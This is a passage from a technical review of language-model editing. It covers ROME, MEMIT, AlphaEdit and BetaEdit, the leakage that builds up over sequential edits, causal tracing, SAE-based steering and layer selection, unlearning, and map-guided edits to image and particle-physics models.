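Suppose a second concept has unit direction e, and the cosine between e and the deleted direction d is 0.3. When only the second concept is present, x = e and its readout e·x is 1. The deletion turns x into e − 0.3d, which unintentionally reduces the readout by 9%, to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The loss is the square of the cosine because the deletion removes a component of length 0.3 along d, and only 0.3 of that component lies along e.

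When both concepts are present at strength one, the readout of the second falls 30%, from 1.3 before the deletion to 0.91 after it. Most of that fall comes from removing interference that the first concept had been adding. Removing it may still do harm, because later layers were trained with the interference in place.

Deleting one concept removes very little of an unrelated one. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B have a typical cosine of 0.016, so deleting one removes about 0.02% of the other. Deleting 100 random directions removes about 2.4% of every other direction on average. Related concepts overlap more, so most of the damage from deleting one is likely to fall on its neighbours.

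An atlas could help here, because an editor who knows about e can protect it. The editor measures the first concept with a = (d − 0.3e)/0.91 instead of d, and subtracts (a·x)d. Because a·d = 1, the edit still removes the first concept, and because a·e = 0, it leaves the second unchanged when it occurs alone. But a consists of only 4,096 numbers, so it can meet at most 4,096 independent conditions. A dictionary for one layer may list more than 100,000 features, so the editor has to choose which neighbours to protect.

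### Protecting a sample of keys

MEMIT, which the group behind ROME introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once. With the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the intended changes in R = V₁ − WK₁, it adds

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the edit to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in that value to reduce disturbance elsewhere. For a single fact, the two edits differ only in strength. In the two-neuron example, MEMIT gives the target 56% of the intended change (1.25/2.25) and the other landmark 11% (0.25/2.25), so the ratio between them is still 0.2. In practice, MEMIT spreads the edit across several layers, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes.

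Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off. They draw 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collect the keys in a matrix K₀. They then construct a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, and add ΔP to the weights instead of Δ. The sampled facts keep their values whatever the edit contains:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

To build P, the method finds the directions along which the sampled keys vary and measures how much activity lies along each. It discards every direction with appreciable activity and restricts the edit to the rest, called the null space. The method otherwise resembles MEMIT, with an added term that protects facts written by earlier edits.

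The projection protects the sampled keys partly by concentrating the leakage on keys outside the sample. For example, if a layer has three neurons and the sampled keys use only the first two, the projection confines the edit to the third. For a target with the key (1, 1, 1), the whole change then has to come through that neuron, so an unsampled text with the key (0, 0, 1) receives all of it. An edit that used all three neurons equally would have given that text one third of the change.

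The projection does not completely protect the sample either. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that 100,000 real keys usually have some activity in every direction, so the true null space contains only zero. AlphaEdit therefore treats activity below a cut-off as zero, and Fang and colleagues set that cut-off at 0.01. As a result, each edit slightly disturbs the sampled facts, and the disturbances add up. Liu and colleagues found that the disturbance grew steadily over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and often exceeded MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also describes the projection as only approximate, because it comes from a finite sample.

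The choice of sample can determine whether a model keeps its abilities after an edit. *Moir* (2026) ran AlphaEdit with a sample from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and with a sample constructed by its own method. The choice made little difference on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. On Qwen3, the WikiText sample left scores on mathematics problems and programming tasks near zero, while the other sample kept them close to those of the unedited model. Encyclopaedia articles contain little code and few worked calculations, which may be why the WikiText sample did not protect those abilities, though that would not explain why the choice mattered so little for the other two models.

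### What single edits change

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by making one edit at a time from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled. Each record includes paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still true. In GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. In the larger GPT-J, that score was 83.0% before editing and 78.9% after, while ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact reduced it to 10.3%.

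Those averages support the second premise for single facts. The neighbours lost 3 or 4 percentage points, which fits a small leakage fraction that changes the answer only where the old one had a narrow lead. Meng and colleagues also ran an older benchmark, zsRE, on which the specificity score did not change. They discount that result because zsRE checks randomly chosen facts, and leakage is most likely between related ones.

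An edit should also spread to some other facts. If an editor changes a person's nationality from American to British, the model's answer about the capital of that person's country should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether edits produce them. The best-performing method put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing weights. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds that edited models do worst on questions that need two steps of reasoning, and that results decline further as the number of steps grows.

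*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between internal representations, and *ChainEdit* (2025) cites evidence that facts with similar embeddings are more likely to be affected. The leakage formula predicts this pattern, since its only inputs are the keys and C. A similar key doesn't imply a logical connection to the edited fact, or vice versa. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answers about Seattle's best-known landmark, which need a second edit.

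An edit's effects on other claims about the same subject are even less predictable. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim the edit did not specify.

An editing method can also work well on average but occasionally ruin a model, so its average says little about any particular edited file. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) applied single ROME edits from CounterFact to fresh copies of three language models and measured perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, and the paper counted any value above 1,000 as collapse. In each of the three models, some single edits caused collapse, and the worst-affected copies also performed far worse on other tasks. One possible cause is a large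 leakage fraction, which occurs when the target's key lies along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

Even the reported success rates overstate how often an edit changes what the model would tell a user. Editing benchmarks commonly measure the probability a model assigns to a prepared answer, but in actual use the model has to write the answer itself, one token at a time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scored the same single edits to a 7-billion-parameter chat model in the usual way and under conditions closer to real use. On its question-answering set, QAEdit, ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5% and MEMIT's from 92.9% to 55.2%. MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, fell from 96.7% to 28.8% on zsRE.

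### Thousands of edits in succession

A deployed model would need more than one correction, and leakage accumulates. Suppose each of 2,000 edits passes 1% of its change to the same unrelated key. That key's value moves by about 0.01 × √2000, or 45% of one full edit, if the changes point in independent directions, and by 20 full edits if they all point the same way.

Early experiments showed that editing can damage a model quickly. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edited models lost abilities unrelated to the edited facts, and proposed a remedy called RECT, which discards all but the largest entries of each update. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that performance fell sharply after only 10 edits with MEND, and that larger models generally lost more from the same number of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads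 to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one at a time. Scores on neighbouring facts declined throughout, though MEMIT overwrote just over a third as many of its own earlier edits as ROME did.

Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. Afterwards, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and about 50% by chance. On six general language tasks, the AlphaEdit model performed as well as the original even after 3,000 edits. But the 2,000 edits had reduced its score on neighbouring facts from 89.5% to 67.9%, a much larger loss than ROME's single edits had caused in smaller models.

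Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these figures using the original code. They also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text. A fault in the text-generation code caused part of the problem, but the incoherence persisted after they replaced that code, and they could not establish whether the edits were responsible. A model can therefore pass the usual probability tests and still be of little use for writing.

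How well the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked about as well on Qwen2.5-3B as on the original models, but on Gemma-2-2B only 45% of the edits succeeded, no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a rescaling step after Gemma's MLPs, because AlphaEdit assumes that whatever the edit adds to the MLP's output reaches the residual stream unchanged.

When the run continued to 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B was at chance level on CounterFact by 5,000. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones, measured by XSTest, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. All the edits concerned ordinary facts. The model probably lost its refusals as part of a general breakdown, but someone making that many factual corrections would still have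 weakened its safeguards.

Their GPT-J result is hard to believe as it stands, because AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and was back at 98% by 10,000, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real. Liu and colleagues, who made their edits one at a time instead of in batches, found no such dip. In their tests, AlphaEdit's success rate in GPT-J was 95.9% at 5,000 edits and 82.6% at 10,000. Both studies found that AlphaEdit has failed in Llama 3 by 5,000 CounterFact edits.

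To study what breaks down inside the weights, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, split each MLP matrix of Llama 3 8B into rank-one components using singular value decomposition, which orders the components by strength. They then added random changes of equal size to different parts of this spectrum. Changes to the strongest components sharply reduced scores on general language tasks, while changes to the weakest had little effect. In a run of 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 rounds of 100, both the edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. By then the strongest directions were nearly at right angles to their original positions.

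Zhang and colleagues then removed the parts of each update that affected the strongest components. With this filter, called REVIVE, MEMIT still succeeded on 83.5% of zsRE edits to Llama 3 after 10,000 edits. The filter's benefit is better evidence of a causal link than the rotation alone, because the rotation could have been a by-product of the collapse.

BetaEdit, a method by Liu and colleagues, addresses this accumulation. It restores the penalty for disturbing old knowledge, which AlphaEdit had dropped, and adds the keys of all earlier edits to the protected set, recomputing the projection every 1,000 edits. Protecting earlier edits also preserves general abilities, because new updates no longer accumulate along the directions that old ones used, and the total change to the weights stays smaller.

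The table gives their CounterFact results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with each edit made on its own. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of edits for which the model's top answer is the new one, and the second is the percentage of neighbouring prompts for which the top answer is still correct. Requiring the top answer is stricter than comparing two answers, so the scores on neighbours start low.

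| Successive edits | Unedited model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 / 22.3 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 97.3 / 19.4 | 96.8 / 19.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 / 21.6 | 87.1 / 14.4 | 0 / 0 | 89.0 / 15.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 73.2 / 10.2 |

BetaEdit is the only one of the three still working at 10,000 edits. By then, the edited Llama model answers fewer than half as many neighbouring prompts correctly as it did before editing. The loss is worse in Qwen3-4B, from 14.0% to 3.8%. Yet the Llama model still scores 57.4 on MMLU, only slightly below its 60.1 after 300 edits, so an editor who checked only general ability would conclude that the edits had done almost no harm.

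Results are much better on zsRE, where 96.6% of BetaEdit's 10,000 edits succeed and the score on unrelated facts rises. But zsRE chooses those facts at random, as Meng and colleagues warned, so it can easily miss the damage that CounterFact detects. REVIVE's 83.5% also comes from zsRE.

Comparisons between methods depend heavily on how each paper sets up the competing methods. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports a score of zero for MEMIT after 7,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for disturbing earlier edits to MEMIT, but not BetaEdit's projection, and measured a success rate of 93.2% after 10,000 edits. *MEMOIR* also tested GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone and stores each correction in a separate codebook. After 15,000 edits, GRACE changed no unrelated answers in the test and reproduced 99% of the corrections, but only 28% of them carried over to a rephrased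 question. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) claims better results on rephrased questions after 5,000 edits, when the model writes its own answers.

All the best results come from tests where nearly every edit concerns a different subject, which favours them because the keys overlap little. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies repeated edits to the same subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score of its method, RoSE, fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

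Liu and colleagues also tested the condition by taking each key from the last token of the prompt instead of from the subject's name. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so the keys were much more alike. With earlier edits protected as before, the success rate on Llama 3 dropped from 96.8% to 54.7% after 300 edits, and by 2,000 the model no longer worked. Many behaviours that people hope to edit with an atlas, such as flattery or a readiness to refuse, aren't tied to a subject and can arise in almost any conversation. Their keys are probably more like those of a shared last word than those of a named subject such as the Space Needle.

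## Whether knowing what a unit does tells you what to edit

An editor who can compute an exact change to a matrix still has to choose which matrix to change. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, because a search for where the model carries facts had pointed, on average, to the layers around it. That choice assumes the third premise, that an editor can tell what to change from a unit's label and location.

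### Causal tracing

The search method, causal tracing, damages the model's input and then repairs the computation one piece at a time to see which piece brings the right answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
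2. Add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but at one token and one layer replace the activation with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and record the probability of "Seattle".
4. Repeat for every token and every layer.

The score for each position is the share of the lost probability that the repair recovers:

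tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised).

If one repair raised the probability to 0.47, its score would be 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and gave each layer its highest score across the tokens. Tracing is a causal test because it changes activations and measures the result, so it ought to guide an editor better than a label based on observation alone.

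### Tracing scores and successful edits

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, the tracing score peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing located there. The researchers used ROME to edit each fact at layer 6, and again at eight other layers spread through the model's 28. They scored each edit by how far it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest rise possible.

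At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse for facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

This result could partly be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variation that the layer explains probably reflects failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

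Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing scores. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE facts, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero. These tests all used short factual prompts in English and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about behaviours such as flattery or refusal.

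Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose layers 16 to 20 give "Seattle" a 9-point lead over "Paris". If an edit to layer 6 adds 15 points to "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up, "Paris" will win by 6, provided the later layers behave as before. Hase and colleagues propose this kind of overriding as a hypothesis, and they find it surprising because a transformer usually breaks when someone reorders its layers.

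If the edit works by overriding the original information, that information is still in the model. This may not matter to an editor correcting a wrong answer, but it matters a great deal to one trying to remove dangerous knowledge, since a prompt that fails to trigger the override could still bring out the old answer.

### What activates a unit and what the unit causes

Most atlas labels give an editor even less information than tracing does, because they describe only when a unit is active. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the ability to detect a concept carries over to controlling it. The study took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and tested 500 at each of four layers.

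For detection, a method had to separate texts that contained the concept from texts that did not, including some that used a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. For steering, the method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

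| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe is a direction trained to classify activations. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model. It detects about as well as the probe and steers more than five times as well. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept, instead of by their labels, raised the features' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

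A direction that detects a concept well can be the wrong one to add when editing. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and a concept of strength c adds (c, c) to it, while something unrelated of strength n adds (0, n). The activation is then (c, c + n). The best detector uses the direction (1, 0), which reads only the first coordinate, because the unrelated signal affects the second. But adding (1, 0) to the activation gives (c + 1, c + n), the same result as increasing the concept by one and decreasing the unrelated signal by one. To increase the concept alone, the editor needs to add (1, 1). An atlas that lists only good detectors would therefore lead an editor to add the wrong vector.

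SAEs partly avoid this problem because they learn separate vectors for reading and writing each feature. The writing vectors still steered poorly in AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes much of that to the choice of features. It distinguishes input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next.

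To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's writing vector promotes most when projected directly onto the vocabulary. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list rises, weighted by its rank. This takes one run of the model per feature.

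One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Applied at moderate strength, it had no visible effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. When it was applied, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. In Arad and colleagues' sample of 6,800 features, high input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

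Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Scores rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, close to the 0.602 and 0.580 of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. Their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering alone improved the results by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues published. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, so the higher average doesn't help an editor who needs one of those concepts.

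Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached similar scores with better labels. They labelled features with the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference. This surprised them because a feature that tracks a topic need not affect whether the model writes about it.

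Jørgensen and Hansen's result seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. This is probably because Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any tag that no feature matched well. A label that fits a feature very closely may therefore be a fair guide to the feature's effect, but an editor usually starts with a concept and has to take whatever feature the atlas offers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since it finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it.

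Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and think it makes a model less useful in production. A weight edit along the same direction would make the damage permanent.

### Choosing layers with an SAE

Features may help an editor choose where to make a change even if they are poorly suited to making the change itself. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection: SAEs as Stethoscopes, Not Scalpels*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) tested both uses on Gemma-3-4B-IT and favored the first.

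They began with a task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it:

ΔW = W (fine-tuned) − W (base).

Adding all of ΔW to the base model reproduces the fine-tuned one. An editor can also scale the change by adding αΔW, or add it only in some layers. The change comes from ordinary training, so the editor needs the SAEs only to decide which parts of it to use.

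Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,865 number-theory problems. For each of the 16,384 features in a layer's SAE, they divided its average activity on number theory by its average activity on other subjects. A layer's score was its highest ratio. They added 0.8ΔW only in the 14 of 34 layers that scored at least 4.

Accuracy on 540 number-theory problems rose from 29.6% to 39.4%. The z-score divides this difference by its standard error:

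z = (0.394 − 0.296) / √(0.0210² + 0.0196²) = 3.41.

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The table compares this edit with others made from the same task vector. The last column shows how many of the seven mathematics subjects improved significantly.

| Where the change went | Number-theory z-score | Subjects improved |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 layers | +0.13 | 0 |
| 14 layers scoring at least 4 | +3.41 | 5 |
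| The same 14 without layers 30–32 | +3.22 | 6 |
| 11 layers scoring at least 4.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| 17 layers scoring at least 3.5 | +2.33 | 6 |
| Layers 17–27, chosen by hand | +2.59 | 3 |

Restricting the change to some layers clearly helped, since adding it to every layer achieved nothing. It is much less clear that the SAEs were needed to choose the layers. A z-score of 2.59 corresponds to an accuracy of about 37%, so the block of middle layers that the researchers picked by hand came within 2.4 percentage points of the SAE-guided choice. On 540 problems, that gap is too small to be significant by the paper's test. A comparison with randomly chosen sets of 14 layers would show how much the scores contribute, but the paper doesn't include one.

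The scores also rank the layers badly. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removed the three lowest-scoring layers of the 14 and eliminated most of the gain. Removing layers 30 to 32 instead, which include the highest-scoring layer, barely changed performance. Lei and colleagues conclude that the threshold of 4 separates specialised layers from the rest, but if a higher score meant that a layer mattered more to number theory, removing layers 30 to 32 should have caused the larger loss.

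The edit was meant for number theory, but counting and probability, algebra, geometry and prealgebra improved by 5.7 to 8.1 percentage points. These side effects are welcome, but they show that choosing layers didn't confine the change to its target. When the researchers added a second task vector, for counting and probability, at full strength, accuracy in algebra fell from 61.3% to about 50%. The layers they had chosen using SAE scores were largely the same for both subjects, so the scores couldn't be used to separate the two changes. All the tests were in mathematics, so they would not have shown damage to other abilities.

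Using features to shape the change failed. Lei and colleagues kept only the part of ΔW that lay along the number-theory features and added it to the selected layers. This filter retained about 2.1% of the change's norm (its overall size), and the z-score was +1.50. With SAEs of 262,144 features, it retained about 3.5%, and the z-score was +0.79. No subject improved significantly in either case.

Lei and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between directions in activations and changes to weights. Their formula suggests a narrower reason. For each feature direction d, it keeps only the quantity dᵀΔWd, which measures how much the change reads that feature and writes the same feature back. It discards any part of the change that reads one feature and writes another, although a layer has to do that to compute anything new. The filtered edit was also far smaller than the unfiltered one,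 so it may have failed partly because it was too weak. The experiment is good evidence against this filter, but it doesn't rule out other ways of using features to design an edit, some of which have worked.

What the model learned in fine-tuning mattered at least as much as the choice of layers. A task vector from fine-tuning on 20,000 mixed-subject problems, added the same way, gave a number-theory z-score of only +0.46.

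### Locating knowledge in order to remove it

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Overriding that knowledge isn't enough, so the location of the edit could matter more than it does for correcting an answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In their tests, training only the components that tracing selected often worked no better than training the whole model. They argue that a different kind of localisation helps.

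Guo and colleagues base their argument on how a model recalls a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. Some MLP layers look up what the model has learned about the athlete and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport from the stream and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, and Guo and colleagues found that it tends to select the extraction components, which serve many facts. Editing those components can block one route to the answer while leaving the lookup unchanged.

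Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training linear probes to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, then selecting the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose fastest. A sudden rise in accuracy indicates which layers put the information into the residual stream, even though a probe's direction may be useless for steering, as AxBench showed. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, with penalties for changing other facts or ordinary text. They compared the results with edits to components selected by tracing or at random, matching the number of trainable parameters.

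When they rephrased the questions as multiple choice, the models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the others, by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. Probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited with causal tracing, as one would expect if those edits had overridden the knowledge without removing it.

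This also helps explain why Hase and colleagues found no benefit from tracing even when the goal was to erase a fact. They scored erasure by how far the right answer's probability fell, and an override lowers that probability just as well as a real deletion.

Lookup edits had a smaller advantage in other tasks. When Guo and colleagues relabelled every athlete in one sport as a golfer, most methods performed about equally. On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice questions and disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less, but retraining recovered too little from any model to distinguish the methods. The researchers also had to identify the lookup layers by hand, using earlier work on how models recall facts. A typical atlas entry doesn't indicate whether a unit looks information up or extracts it.

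Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so one localisation method can usually be checked only against another. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting knowledge in weights they had chosen beforehand. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

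Boglioni and colleagues then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove three groups and keep the other three. The methods suppressed the answers well but mostly missed the weights that held the information, and attacks could bring it back. When the researchers supplied the true location, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details thoroughly and withstood the attacks. This is strong evidence that an accurate map would help with unlearning, but weaker evidence that any existing map would, because ordinary training doesn't confine knowledge to a known set of weights, and planted knowledge may be easier to separate from the rest.

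How much a removal damages other knowledge also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varies only the model. With all three algorithms it tested, models with less overlap between their representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

Locations can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed map while further training changes the weights, and finds that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which components will matter after that training. Someone who uses an atlas of the original Gemma to edit a fine-tuned copy starts with this problem, because fine-tuning has already changed the weights.

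Knowing what a unit does can shorten the list of places to try, which is a weaker form of the third premise. For steering, it is most useful to know what the unit causes, and for removing a fact, where the model looks the fact up. Neither is enough to determine what change to make to the weights. In both Lei's and Guo's experiments, that change came from fine-tuning. The editor also has to compare the result with edits made elsewhere, because an edit can work just as well in a place that no one would have chosen from a map.

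## Map-guided edits that worked, and models built to be edited

In a few cases, researchers have used a map of a network's units to make a lasting change to its weights, then measured what else the change affected. These networks are small, and some process images or physics data instead of text. Other researchers have trained networks whose parts are easier to find, change or remove.

### Turning down a feature in an image classifier

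*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) edits the last layer of an image classifier, where the link between a feature and the output is easiest to follow. The main network is ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. Flovik fine-tuned it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes such as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. The aim was to use an SAE to stop the network recognising one class without affecting the other nine, not to repair a fault.

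Just before its last layer, ResNet-18 summarises an image as 512 numbers, x. The score for class i is the sum of w_ij·x_j over all 512, where w_ij is the weight from number j to class i. Flovik trained an SAE on x and chose the feature that was strongest, on average, on images of the target class. If c_j is entry j of that feature's direction, the edit is

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|).

A larger α suppresses the feature more, and replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature. The formula shrinks the weights from number j by the same factor for every class, so it leaves the other classes unaffected only if they rely on different numbers.

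In ResNet-18, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly changed accuracy on the other classes. The method also worked on ViT-B/16, an image transformer with about 86 million parameters. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes shared more features, the side effects were larger but still limited. Ten SAEs trained from different starting weights produced different dictionaries but much the same suppression, so disagreement between dictionaries need not matter for a feature that dominates a class.

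Flovik also estimates how strong an edit has to be. The critical threshold is the α at which an image's score for its own class reaches zero, and for weak edits it is roughly

α_crit ≈ Σ w_ij·x_j / Σ |c_j|·w_ij·x_j.

For example, suppose an image has a church score of 8, with 6 points from a number where |c_j| is 0.8 and 2 points from one where it is 0.1. The estimate is 8/(4.8 + 0.2) = 1.6. But the first weight reaches zero at α = 1.25 and can't fall further, so the score reaches zero only at α = 10. The prediction changes much sooner. If "golf ball" scores 3 from other numbers, it overtakes "church" at α = 1.

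Some side effects would have been hard to guess from a feature's label. Suppressing a "tower" feature barely changed accuracy on churches, probably because the network also recognises them by steeples and stained glass. It reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are column-shaped, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws.

Flovik also adapted ROME to images. The adapted method needs one example image and no map, yet it suppressed a class about as well as the SAE-guided edit, with similarly small side effects. The SAE therefore did not improve the result for that task, but it did give the editor finer features to choose from and a way to estimate how strong the edit should be. The last layer is also easier to edit safely than most, because no later layer can amplify the change.

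### Repairing a particle-physics model

In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) repaired a real fault and tested the repair more widely. Their network, OmniLearned, is a transformer pretrained on more than a billion jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Its smallest version has 3.3 million parameters. Physicists can use it as a tagger, to pick out jets that come from a given particle, such as the W boson.

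A tagger should ignore an added particle with almost no energy, a requirement called infrared safety. OmniLearned's cut-off was set to keep 80% of W jets, but the model kept only 54% after the researchers added to each jet one photon carrying a thousandth of the jet's momentum.

They traced the fault to the mixture of training data. The softest photons in the JetClass dataset have a momentum of about 0.85 GeV, while JetClass-II contains softer ones. The model had learned to use soft neutral particles to tell the datasets apart. When the researchers added a 0.3 GeV photon to a W jet from JetClass, the model's probability that the jet came from JetClass fell from 99% to 1.5%. An earlier model, trained only on JetClass, did not have the fault.

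To locate the units responsible, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with its output on the same jet without the photon. One head accounted for 58% of the change in the tagger's score, and two others for 19% and 17%. The researchers then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the input to each of these three heads and looked for features that fired on particles too soft for JetClass but not on ordinary ones. The features also had to be more selective than nearly all the entries in a random dictionary. At the main head, the best feature fired on every too-soft particle the researchers added and on only 0.8% of real neutral particles in JetClass.

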